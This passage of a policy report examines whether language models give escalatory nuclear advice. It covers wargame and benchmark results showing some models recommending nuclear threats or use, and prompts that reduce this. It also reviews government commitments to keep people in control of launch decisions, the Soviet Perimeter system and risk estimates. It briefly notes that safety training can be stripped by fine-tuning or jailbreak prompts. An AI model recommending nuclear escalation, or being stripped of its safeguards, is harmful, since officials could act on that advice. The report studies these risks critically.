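Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model picked one. The most conciliatory choice any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times, or about 7 per cent of the time. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" because it challenges the assumption that AI systems will default to cooperation.

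A simpler explanation is how the game was scored. On each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that made a concession therefore usually lost territory. In Claude's game against itself, one side was 3.95 points behind on turn 5. It won after threatening its opponent's cities on turn 7, when the opponent made a lesser nuclear threat.

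The rules also rewarded the first use of nuclear weapons. A threat against cities earned its full value only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. Destruction weakened both sides' forces, but territory decided the winner, not the number of deaths. The models could not see the scores, but they saw the results of each turn and could learn from them.

Nobody has shown that people would have played this game more cautiously. A human player who wanted to win, and knew that no one would die, might also have refused to concede. The models' refusal to concede in the game is therefore weak evidence that they would leave concessions out of their advice to a real government.

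### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice models gave on single decisions, outside of any game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The other 75 were about arms control, building nuclear weapons, and stopping other states from building them. The researchers varied which country was asking for advice and some of the wording, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

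In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. In one scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of the country's nuclear arsenal. The first three columns of figures show how often each model picked three of the options, and the last shows how often it gave the same answer all five times.

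| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Same answer in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.5% | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.9% | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55.4% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.8% | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32.4% | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.4% | 15.1% | Under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.0% | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% |
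| Qwen3 | 45.2% | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% |

Every model recommended no escalation more often than any other option. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, compared with the 40 per cent expected from picking at random. Nearly all of these recommendations were threats. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats this readily could make such threats seem normal.

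The benchmark cannot show that the models are too aggressive, because its scenarios have no correct answers and no experts answered them for comparison. A state that has lost half its nuclear weapons might well threaten to use the rest, and some states have declared policies to that effect.

The results also differed by subject. GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate with arms control in about 70 per cent of answers, although Gemini recommended not escalating more often than any other model. When asked whether to build nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99 per cent of the time. A test of crisis behaviour alone would therefore miss much of the advice a model might give on nuclear policy.

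### How much the answers change

On average, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. If ten officers each ask it once, separately, the chance that at least one of them gets that advice is 89 per cent. An official who already favours a nuclear threat could also keep asking until the model recommends one, and then show colleagues only that answer.

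Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in the escalation scenarios but also recommended nuclear use most often, so a consistent model is not necessarily cautious.

On average across the eight models, 31 per cent of answers included a nuclear threat or nuclear use when North Korea was asking for advice, compared with 20 per cent for Pakistan and just under 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

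Jensen and colleagues also tested adding two sentences, one stating that the situation threatened the country's survival and the other that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike. Together they raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. When the added text mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek showed a significant change, of 5.4 points.

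DeepSeek's share rose from about 16 to 24 per cent. In real use, staff might add such sentences just to report what their colleagues think, without meaning to influence the answer. The model's advice could then seem to confirm an opinion it had partly copied from the question.

Fixed options may also distort the results. In a small follow-up, the researchers added "none of the above" and asked models that picked it to describe an alternative. Models picked it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 28 of 72 answers on other subjects. Only one of the 40 alternatives they described had a nuclear element. Models may therefore propose nuclear action less often when they write their own advice, but the sample is too small to estimate how much less.

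### Reducing escalatory advice

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested ways to reduce escalation that need no technical skill. They repeated Rivera's 14-day game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and changed either the temperature or the prompt. One prompt summarised research on escalation in about 50 words. In another, they asked the model to write down how it would balance its aims against the risk of provoking an opponent, and in a third, to write down ways to de-escalate. They ran each version ten times.

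| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Reflection on aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The game still became more violent over the 14 days. On the last day, the average score was 11.1 without any change, 6.7 at the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt. That prompt also eliminated nuclear attacks, but the ten original runs had included only about six, which could all have come from one or two runs.

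Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They picked Mistral-7B as a hard test because it had little safety training, and they expected it to escalate more than Rivera's models, but it apparently did not. In Rivera's study, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and GPT-3.5 averaged 20.9 in the same scenario, though the two studies' scores may not be comparable. The remedies may also work on larger models, but this experiment does not establish that.

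The score also measures only how forceful the actions were, not whether they worked. A model that always recommended doing nothing would do well. In Payne's games without a deadline, opponents took advantage of GPT-5.2's restraint and beat it every time. Those games rewarded aggression, but real opponents can exploit restraint too. A useful test of a de-escalation prompt would also check whether the advice still deterred an attack.

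Lowering the temperature mainly makes a model repeat its most likely answer. That helps if extreme recommendations are rare results of random sampling, but if the most likely answer were a nuclear threat, the model would recommend one nearly every time. A lower temperature also would not fix the inconsistency that Shrivastava and colleagues found, in which differently worded prompts produced different advice even at a temperature of zero.

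Safety training appears to have a larger effect. GPT-4 without safety training launched nuclear attacks in about 7 per cent of its actions, while the trained version launched none. The comparison is not exact, because the untrained version also saw less of the game's history and was worse at following instructions. Rivera and colleagues warn that others can remove safety training quite easily, by training a model further or using prompts designed to get around its limits. An armed force that adapts a commercial model would therefore have to test it again.

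### From simulations to real advice

GPT-5.2's results in the tournament and the benchmark show how much the design matters. In the tournament, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in nine of 14 appearances. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers to the escalation scenarios. Part of the gap arises because the tournament figure counts whole games, while the benchmark figure counts single answers. But even if GPT-5.2 reached that level only once in each of the nine appearances, that would be about 3 per cent of its roughly 280 tournament choices, hundreds of times the benchmark rate.

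The two tests differed in several ways that could explain this. In the tournament, the model played a leader who could win or lose, the fighting built up over many turns, and the opponent was another model. In the benchmark, it played an adviser and answered one question. The adviser role is closer to how a government would use a model, but the single question is less realistic, because a real crisis develops over time and staff would probably return to the same model with each new event.

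The role a model plays may encourage aggression. Payne's prompts described one leader as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take high risks, and a model playing that character may behave in ways it would not recommend to a president. But the descriptions cannot fully explain the models' behavior, because the three models behaved very differently with the same descriptions, and each kept its own style whichever side it played.

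Models' sensitivity to how a question is posed is more likely to carry over to practice than any particular rate of nuclear use, because it appeared in quite different tests. Deadlines, the country asking for advice, added opinions and simple rewording all changed the answers of at least some models. A study by Touchent, cited by Jensen and colleagues, also found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

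The country a model acts for can affect its choices in opposite directions in different tests. In an earlier benchmark by Jensen and others, which Elbaum and Panter summarise, models were most aggressive when they acted for the United States or Britain. In the nuclear benchmark, models were least likely to recommend nuclear options for the United States. These results do not contradict each other, because the earlier test covered other kinds of force, but neither result could have been used to predict the other.

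These studies are not a basis for predicting how models released since then would behave. GPT-4 was much less violent than GPT-3.5 in Rivera's game, yet the later models in Payne's tournament often used nuclear weapons. The two games had different rules, so this does not show that models have become more aggressive. A military system also has its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change its advice. The studies tested only general-purpose models without these additions.

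None of the six studies tested whether a model's advice changes what a person decides, and this is the largest gap. Lamparth and colleagues included people, but the people played separately from the models. Jensen and colleagues leave the question to future research. The aircraft-identification experiments found that people do sometimes follow wrong advice from a machine. Those participants could check the advice against a picture, but no picture could show someone whether a nuclear threat will make an enemy back down.

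A less extreme recommendation may have more influence than an extreme one, which an official might reject at once. A model that suggested nuclear strikes too often could also soon lose its users' trust. If a model drafts four options for a president and all of them involve force, the president might pick the mildest without noticing that negotiation was missing, and counting the model's nuclear recommendations would not detect the omission.

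Researchers could test the effect on people directly by giving officers the same crisis and randomly assigning them to work without a model, with a model's ordinary advice, or with advice deliberately tilted towards force. They would need about 200 independent decisions in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent in the share who recommend a nuclear threat. Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 experts, who worked in teams and so produced only 48 sets of decisions.

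## Why people kept the nuclear launch decision in 2024 and 2025

Language models can recommend a nuclear strike, but there is no public evidence that any government has given an AI system the power to order one. In 2024 and 2025, several governments and the UN General Assembly endorsed human control of the launch decision in writing. Most of these texts described what nuclear-armed states were already doing, so they do not explain the practice. The most likely reasons are that leaders want to keep the decision for themselves and that a state with a secure second-strike force would gain little by automating it.

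### The wording of 2022

Most new American administrations issue a Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy. In the 2022 review, the Biden administration promised to involve a person in every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted similar wording that year.

The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the launch order to the information behind it. But the review does not list the critical actions, so an administration could decide that a classifier that analyzes satellite images, several steps away from the president, is not one of them. The review is also only policy, so the next president can replace it.

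Chris McGuire, who worked at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk how the sentence came about. A national commission on AI had recommended limits on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in the middle of that year he suggested that the government adopt one. He remembers Pentagon officials finding the idea weird and asking why anyone would hand such a decision to AI. He says the sentence got into the review almost because they had bigger things to argue about. This is one participant's recollection, but it suggests that the Pentagon was not giving up anything it had planned to do.

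McGuire wanted something narrower than the published text. He calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be very useful in early warning. He wants to reserve for humans only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The US-China statement of November 2024

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the same sentence in their own accounts of the meeting. Pranay Vaddi, then a White House arms control official, says the United States had worked for a couple of years to get China to make such a statement. He considers the statement a success but would not call it an agreement. Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step.

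The sentence covers only the launch decision, so China and the United States could both keep to it while using AI to detect missiles, assess an enemy's intentions and draft the options a leader chooses from. It is not legally binding and provides no way to check compliance.

Checking that only people can order a launch would be hard even if both sides wanted it. A foreign inspector could watch a launch crew rehearse with keys and codes but could not tell from the rehearsal whether a dormant program could send the order in a war. To rule that out, the inspector would need to examine the software and procedures that a state guards most closely, and the state could install different software the next day.

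The United States and China may not mean the same thing by "human control." Su and colleagues point out that some states may take it to mean that a person must act first, and others that a person supervises a system and can step in. They also say that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to the software of command systems, a much narrower meaning than the American one.

### Section 1638 and Strategic Command

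Congress wrote the principle into law a month later, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025. AGORA's *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence* reproduces the text. Congress first gives its opinion that AI could strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient, provided that it does not make the most critical strategic assets easier to compromise. It then declares a US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

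The FY2025 NDAA's section on AI in nuclear command uses the word "should", sets no penalty and requires no report to Congress. Courts and agencies generally treat such declarations as guidance, so the section is weaker than some descriptions of it. For example, *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by Encode, a campaign group that lobbied for the section, says that it ensures human control. The statement also calls it the first American policy on AI in nuclear command. It appears to be the first in a statute, but the 2022 review came earlier.

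Vaddi reads the phrase about positive human actions as going further than the earlier texts, because it could require a field commander who receives a nuclear order to act personally, in addition to the president. In another respect, the phrase is narrower than the 2022 wording, because it covers carrying out a decision but not the information behind it.

Strategic Command has been more open about using AI for that information. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes two Strategic Command commanders. In October 2024, General Cotton said that advanced AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". In March 2026, his successor called AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission, for analysing and interpreting large streams of data. Cotton had told Congress that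 people would keep authority over decisions. Such testimony describes how a command intends to work but cannot bind a president.

### The UN resolution and the nuclear-armed states' votes

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This demand is broader than the US-China statement. The preamble also mentions hallucinations, misleading outputs and shorter response times, so the sponsors were concerned about bad information as well as automatic launch.

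General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding. The resolution urges nuclear-armed states to publish their policies and to inform other governments about them voluntarily, "without prejudice to national security". Mexico, which introduced the draft, assured delegates that the text created no new mechanism or process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

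No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. The full vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore.

Three of the opponents, France, Britain and the United States, gave a joint explanation. In the *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered by France, they objected that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament. In the same paragraph, the three governments repeated their commitment to human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. They may also have disliked being told to publish doctrine, or the resolution's premise that only abolition can guarantee safety, but they gave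 neither as a reason. Their explanation cannot be assumed to apply to Russia, Israel and North Korea, which have different relations with the UN and with one another.

The joint statement dates from October 2025, so the Trump administration had endorsed the broader 2022 wording by then. Voting against the resolution therefore did not mean supporting automatic launch.

| Commitment | Legal force | What it covers |
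|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Policy that a president can change | The order and actions critical to informing it |
| British and French statements, 2022 | National policy | The order and actions critical to informing it |
| US-China statement, November 2024 | Political statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Declaration of policy in a statute | Human action in carrying out a president's decision, and other safeguards |
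| Strategic Command statements, 2024 to 2026 | Description of the command's own practice | Human authority over decisions, with AI analysing data |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | Recommendation | All nuclear command, control and communications |

None of the six provides for verification.

### Older practice and newer promises

People made the nuclear launch decision long before these six texts were written. Vaddi remarks that a government could have fed its nuclear war plan into a computer long ago, without AI, and let the computer carry it out. The French and British governments call their position a long-standing policy. If all six texts disappeared, the launch procedures would probably stay the same, at least at first.

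The promises can still make it harder to automate the decision later. A president who wanted to do so would have to withdraw a public commitment or break it in secret, and officials who objected could cite it. But the promises do not explain why nobody automated the decision before 2022.

The governments that keep AI away from the launch decision are adding it to intelligence and planning, so a good explanation has to account for why they treat these uses differently. It also has to fit the case of Perimeter, the Soviet system for getting launch orders through after an attack on the leadership, because no state is known to have come closer to automating retaliation.

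### Authority and military advantage

Leaders' wish to keep their own authority fits both facts. A president remains formally in charge if a program only summarises reports, but not if it launches missiles. Vaddi argues that the American system was designed for a president to bring personal experience and political judgement to the decision, and he sees the use of nuclear weapons as a political act rather than the result of a calculation. Leaders as different as Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin have all concentrated power in their own hands, so it is hard to imagine any of them giving up their most important decision. The evidence is indirect, since leaders seldom explain such motives, and officials who defend a system tend to describe its purpose favourably.

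Leaders strongly want to keep this authority, but they have given up some of it when they feared losing the ability to retaliate, for example by being killed before they could give the order. In the 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him.

The strength of that fear depends on whether a state's weapons and command system would survive an attack. McGuire argues that the United States would take on substantial risk for minimal benefit if it removed the president from the first decision to use nuclear weapons. It has planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders, and it is confident that its forces would carry out a valid order. A submarine on patrol can fire hours or days after an attack, so saving a president a few minutes adds little to deterrence. Faster intelligence analysis is useful every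 day and in every conventional war. This difference explains well why governments have used AI for analysis but left the launch decision to people.

It also implies that states with less secure forces should be more tempted to automate. North Korea is the clearest current example. A law it passed in 2022 requires its forces to strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command system. The wording may mean only that officers have standing orders, and there is no public evidence of a machine that would launch the strike. This case and the Soviet one both fit the pattern, which is suggestive, but two cases are far too few to establish a rule.

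McGuire's reasoning applies to the first use of nuclear weapons. After that, he thinks "all bets are off" and expects governments to delegate many decisions, perhaps some of them to AI. Vaddi describes a milder version, in which a president approves a general plan and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and strike individual targets. The United States has no such nuclear weapons. If it did, the president would still make the decision that the 2024 statement keeps under human control, while machines made the later decisions about individual targets.

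### Distrust, old equipment and the law

Many officials distrust AI in this role. In 2019 Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that nobody advocated military AI more strongly than he did, but that he made an exception for nuclear command and control. The preamble to the UN resolution lists similar worries. Distrust also helps to explain why AI may advise but not launch, since people have a chance to correct bad advice.

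Distrust of AI cannot have caused a practice that began before modern AI existed. The Pentagon officials McGuire remembers thought the question strange, and they do not seem to have weighed the technology and rejected it. Distrust is also the reason most likely to weaken as the models improve. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed McGuire and Vaddi, said he would now choose a driverless taxi over an average human driver every time, and he expects software to surpass tired junior analysts within five to ten years. Vaddi largely agreed about the analysts, but he objected to automating the launch because he saw launching as a political choice, and a more accurate model would not change that.

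The age of the equipment cannot explain why people kept the launch decision, because automatic retaliation does not need a modern model. The Soviet Union built most of what automatic retaliation would have required with the electronics of the early 1980s. Much of the American system is too old to run modern AI, and military engineers certify changes to it slowly, which probably delays the use of trained models in missile warning and communications.

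The law is unlikely to be the common reason that countries kept the launch decision with people, though it may reinforce the practice in some of them. American law gives the president sole authority to order a launch, but a president could sign an order in advance setting out when a system should fire, and defenders of the system could argue that the decision was still the president's. Section 1638 is a better obstacle because its phrase about positive human actions concerns the execution of the order, but it is only a declaration of policy. Members of Congress from both parties have sought an outright ban since 2023, which suggests that they did not think existing law contained one. China and Russia have quite different legal systems and are not known to have automated the decision either.

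### What diplomatic pressure achieved

The evidence that diplomacy led to the promises is stronger than the evidence that it is why people kept the launch decision in practice. China seldom comments on nuclear policy, and according to Vaddi it made the 2024 statement after long American effort. Nothing suggests that China had been planning to automate its launch decision and gave up the plan in return.

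Domestic pressure may have helped produce section 1638. Encode, a campaign group, says it worked with the armed services committees of both houses and helped develop key parts of the section, though it has reason to exaggerate its influence. Congress also had a recent example in the position that Biden and Xi had taken three weeks before the final bill appeared. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) connected the provision to that position.

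Pressure from the UN seems to have had little effect on the United States. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States voted for a general resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. American diplomats said the later text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. In its *Explanation of vote* (2025) on nuclear resolutions, the US delegation said that disarmament did not suffer from "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements", and blamed China and Russia. American support for the UN process fell sharply within a year, but the commitment to human control stayed the same. That commitment would probably have weakened if UN pressure had been sustaining it.

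*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, published by the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step that is still limited by rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The resolution has kept the subject on the General Assembly's agenda for the following year, which gives other governments another chance to ask the nine nuclear-armed states for details.

### Perimeter and its human crew

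In the best public account of how Perimeter worked, people had a role at both the start and the end of the process, although the system is often described as a machine that would destroy the world by itself. That account, Thompson's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Wired, 2009), relies largely on Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on the system.

According to that account, Perimeter entered service in 1985 and normally lay dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. It then used seismic, radiation and pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected them, it checked whether the General Staff's communication links still worked. If they did, the system was designed to do nothing, on the assumption that someone in authority was still alive. If the links were down, it passed the authority to launch to the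 duty officers in a deep bunker. Once those officers ordered a launch, special rockets would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

The machine could thus transfer launch authority, but officers had to exercise it. It is less clear how freely they could have decided, since they would have been underground with evidence of nuclear explosions, no contact with their superiors and a procedure that set out the next step. They would have met any definition of a human in the loop, but with almost no way to check the sensor data.

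Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and the leader died. This is plausible, and the requirement for actual explosions would have protected the system against an error like the 1983 false alarm caused by sunlight. But Yarynich had helped to build Perimeter, and no one can test how leaders would have used it.

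McGuire thinks Russia automated part of the launch chain because its leaders do not trust their own people to fire and because its armed forces are less professional than America's. This only partly fits the design, which still depended on a few officers obeying. The fear that an attack would kill the leadership explains the automation at least as well. The United States faced the same danger and responded with an airborne command post whose crew can launch the silo missiles.

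In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Its present design is secret, so it is unknown whether Russia has since added trained models or removed the officers. Russia is also developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-powered torpedo, which McGuire says raises worries about accidental use. A promise about the launch decision does not address what happens after a person orders the launch, when the torpedo would travel far out of anyone's sight.

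### Proposals for an automatic American response

A few Americans have argued for something similar. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Lowther and McGiffin wrote that faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide how to respond and give the order. They suggested an AI-based system that would do all three, following preset responses. A president would still have chosen those responses, but before the war and without knowing its circumstances.

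Their concern about time is reasonable, but it applies mainly to missiles in silos. A false alarm that a president might have questioned would also set off the automatic response. The Pentagon did not adopt the idea. According to Vaddi, a spokesman said in 2026 that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons and that no change was under consideration.

A stronger argument for automation is that it could make threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war over an ally's territory is hard to believe because the leader would have strong reasons to back down when the moment came. If the response is automated, the leader can no longer back down. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this reasoning in survey experiments with British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public, using an imagined crisis over a Russian invasion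 of Estonia. They found that automated nuclear threats can seem more credible than other nuclear threats and can make people more willing to back down. They consider such systems extremely dangerous and do not recommend them.

The finding identifies a real incentive, but a more credible threat is not necessarily a safer one. Suppose an attack by a rival would have a 5 per cent chance of provoking nuclear retaliation from a human leader and a 90 per cent chance from a machine. An attack would then be 18 times as likely to lead to nuclear war with the machine. To reduce the overall risk of nuclear war, automation would therefore have to cut the chance of an attack to less than one-eighteenth of what it was with a human leader. False alarms would make the required cut larger.

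Survey answers about an imagined crisis are also a weak guide to what a government would do. For the machine to make a threat more credible in a real crisis, the rival would have to believe that it existed and that nobody could switch it off. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so the system could not have made Soviet threats more convincing, and its builders must have wanted it for some other purpose. A leader who wanted the added credibility would have to publicize the loss of control, which is what leaders have been least willing to accept.

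### The pending American law

Congress may soon turn the American commitment into a legal prohibition. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft defence act for 2027 that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June. The draft would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", which section 1638 does not do. The ban has support from both parties, since the Republican majority accepted it along with much of a Democratic bill on military AI.

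The committee's draft left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill eight days earlier. AI could therefore still help choose the targets in a war plan, and the draft's nuclear ban would not cover AI used in the intelligence that a president relies on when deciding to carry out that plan. The draft would also require that commanders be able to supervise and stop AI systems used in weapons, and would create a record of failures and near misses.

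By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defense authorization act, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put robust rules into the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). The 2026 act seems to have added nothing about AI and nuclear launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* covers that act's main nuclear provisions, on missiles, bombers and new warheads, but mentions none on this subject.

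### The US-China talks of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Kimball wrote that the human-in-the-loop principle still had no agreed definitions, rules or way to hold anyone accountable, and urged Trump and Xi to begin talks on AI in nuclear systems when they met that month. After the meeting, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could help one side explain that a faulty system had caused an alarming move, but only if it covered military systems and the other side believed the explanation.

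The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by "SI", short for super intelligence, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) paraphrases this as military decisions that use AI.

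Bessent's own words concern decisions that a machine makes, so a commander who follows a model's advice could still say that a person made the decision. The paraphrase would cover that case too, along with most of what armed forces now do with AI. Neither version specifies what the person must do. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

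No written statement released after the talks contains the 2026 understanding, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports China's account, which was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a general principle that does not mention military decisions. In 2024, both governments had published the same sentence about nuclear weapons. If Bessent described the 2026 understanding correctly, it covers far more military activity than that sentence, but it rests on an interview with him, and he does not run the armed forces.

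Larger groups of countries have found it no easier to agree. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that UN talks on autonomous weapons ended the same week without a firm commitment, after opposition from large arms producers including the United States and Russia. The talks left open whether any future rules would be legally binding.

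## The chain from an AI error to nuclear use, and what can break it

Promises about the launch decision apply only at the end of a longer series of events. For an AI error to cause a nuclear war, people must miss the error, act on it, and then fail to contain the fighting. Assigning a probability to each step helps show which assumptions matter most and where a safeguard would take effect, but it does not give a reliable forecast because nobody has measured most of these probabilities.

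### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an AI system makes a serious error during a crisis between two nuclear-armed states once every five years on average, or 0.2 times a year. In one case in ten, nobody catches the error and one side takes military action because of it. One such action in ten leads to an armed clash, and one such clash in twenty leads to nuclear use. The annual risk is then:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

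Over 20 years, this adds up to about 0.2 per cent. Each figure after the first applies only if the step before it has happened.

The figures are illustrative, and the evidence for them is thin. The false report about the Chinese ship is the closest known example of the initial error, but the United States and China were not in a crisis at the time. The Minab strike shows that a false record can pass several reviews and lead to an attack, although AI was not the main cause. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and no armed clash followed. India and Pakistan fought in 2025 without using nuclear weapons. These cases are too few to tell a 5 per cent chance from a 15 per cent one.

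Errors in the estimates also multiply. If all four figures are three times as high, the annual risk is 81 times as high (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). It is then 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.15, or about 0.8 per cent, which adds up to about 15 per cent over 20 years. If all four are a third as high, the annual risk is about 1 in 810,000. Two careful people who disagreed only moderately about each step could therefore reach estimates of the annual risk that differ by a factor of more than 6,000.

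### When one system informs several steps

Multiplying the average chances of failure at each step gives the wrong overall probability if errors that get past one step are also more likely to get past the next.

Suppose a language model wrongly reports that a rival is preparing to attack. If staff check the report with the same model, it may repeat the mistake. Planners who ask it how the rival will respond get an answer based on the same false premise. When the rival puts its forces on alert in reply, the model may present the alert as confirmation of the original report.

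In the example, an error had an average chance of 0.1 of leading to military action, and that action had an average chance of 0.1 of leading to a clash. Suppose one error in ten affects a shared system of this kind, and that both chances are 0.55 for such errors and 0.05 for all others. Both averages are still 0.1, but the share of errors that lead to a clash rises from 1 per cent to 3.25 per cent (0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05). The annual risk of nuclear use rises to about 1 in 3,100, more than three times the original figure.

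Links between the steps can also lower the risk. Officers who have just called off an operation because of a false report will probably read the next report more carefully.

### Expert estimates of nuclear war

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. They estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters, or roughly 0.25 and 0.05 per cent a year.

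The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 1 to 18.5 per cent. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) treats such disagreement as some indication of how uncertain the forecasts are. The annual risks implied by earlier surveys listed by Williams and colleagues vary from about 0.05 to 2.2 per cent, partly because the surveys asked about different events.

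Another survey question, closer to the effect of an AI error, concerned a state that wrongly concludes it is under attack and launches nuclear weapons in what it believes is retaliation. The median expert gave this a 1.3 per cent chance before 2030, and the median superforecaster 0.1 per cent. For deliberate nuclear use based on accurate information, the medians were 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent respectively. An AI error could lead to either, since it might also start a conventional war in which a well-informed leader later chose to use nuclear weapons.

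The experts' two figures add up to a risk of roughly 0.4 per cent a year from all causes. The tripled estimate of 0.8 per cent from AI errors alone is about twice that, so anyone who accepts it must think the median expert was much too optimistic. The original estimate of 1 in 10,000 would be a small part of the experts' total.

No published estimate appears to isolate AI's contribution to the risk of nuclear catastrophe. The closest figures are from the survey, in which the median expert thought a policy called "AI risk assessment" would cut that risk by 20 per cent and the median superforecaster thought it would cut it by 7 per cent. These figures do not measure AI's share of the risk, because the policy might prevent only some AI errors, and a world in which governments agreed to it might be safer for other reasons.

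The survey also offers some evidence against the common worry about missile submarines becoming easier to detect, because the median participant would not have changed their forecast if that happened. However, the survey dates from 2024, before language models were used in the Iran war, and few participants had direct experience in Russia, China or the Koreas.

### The case for scepticism

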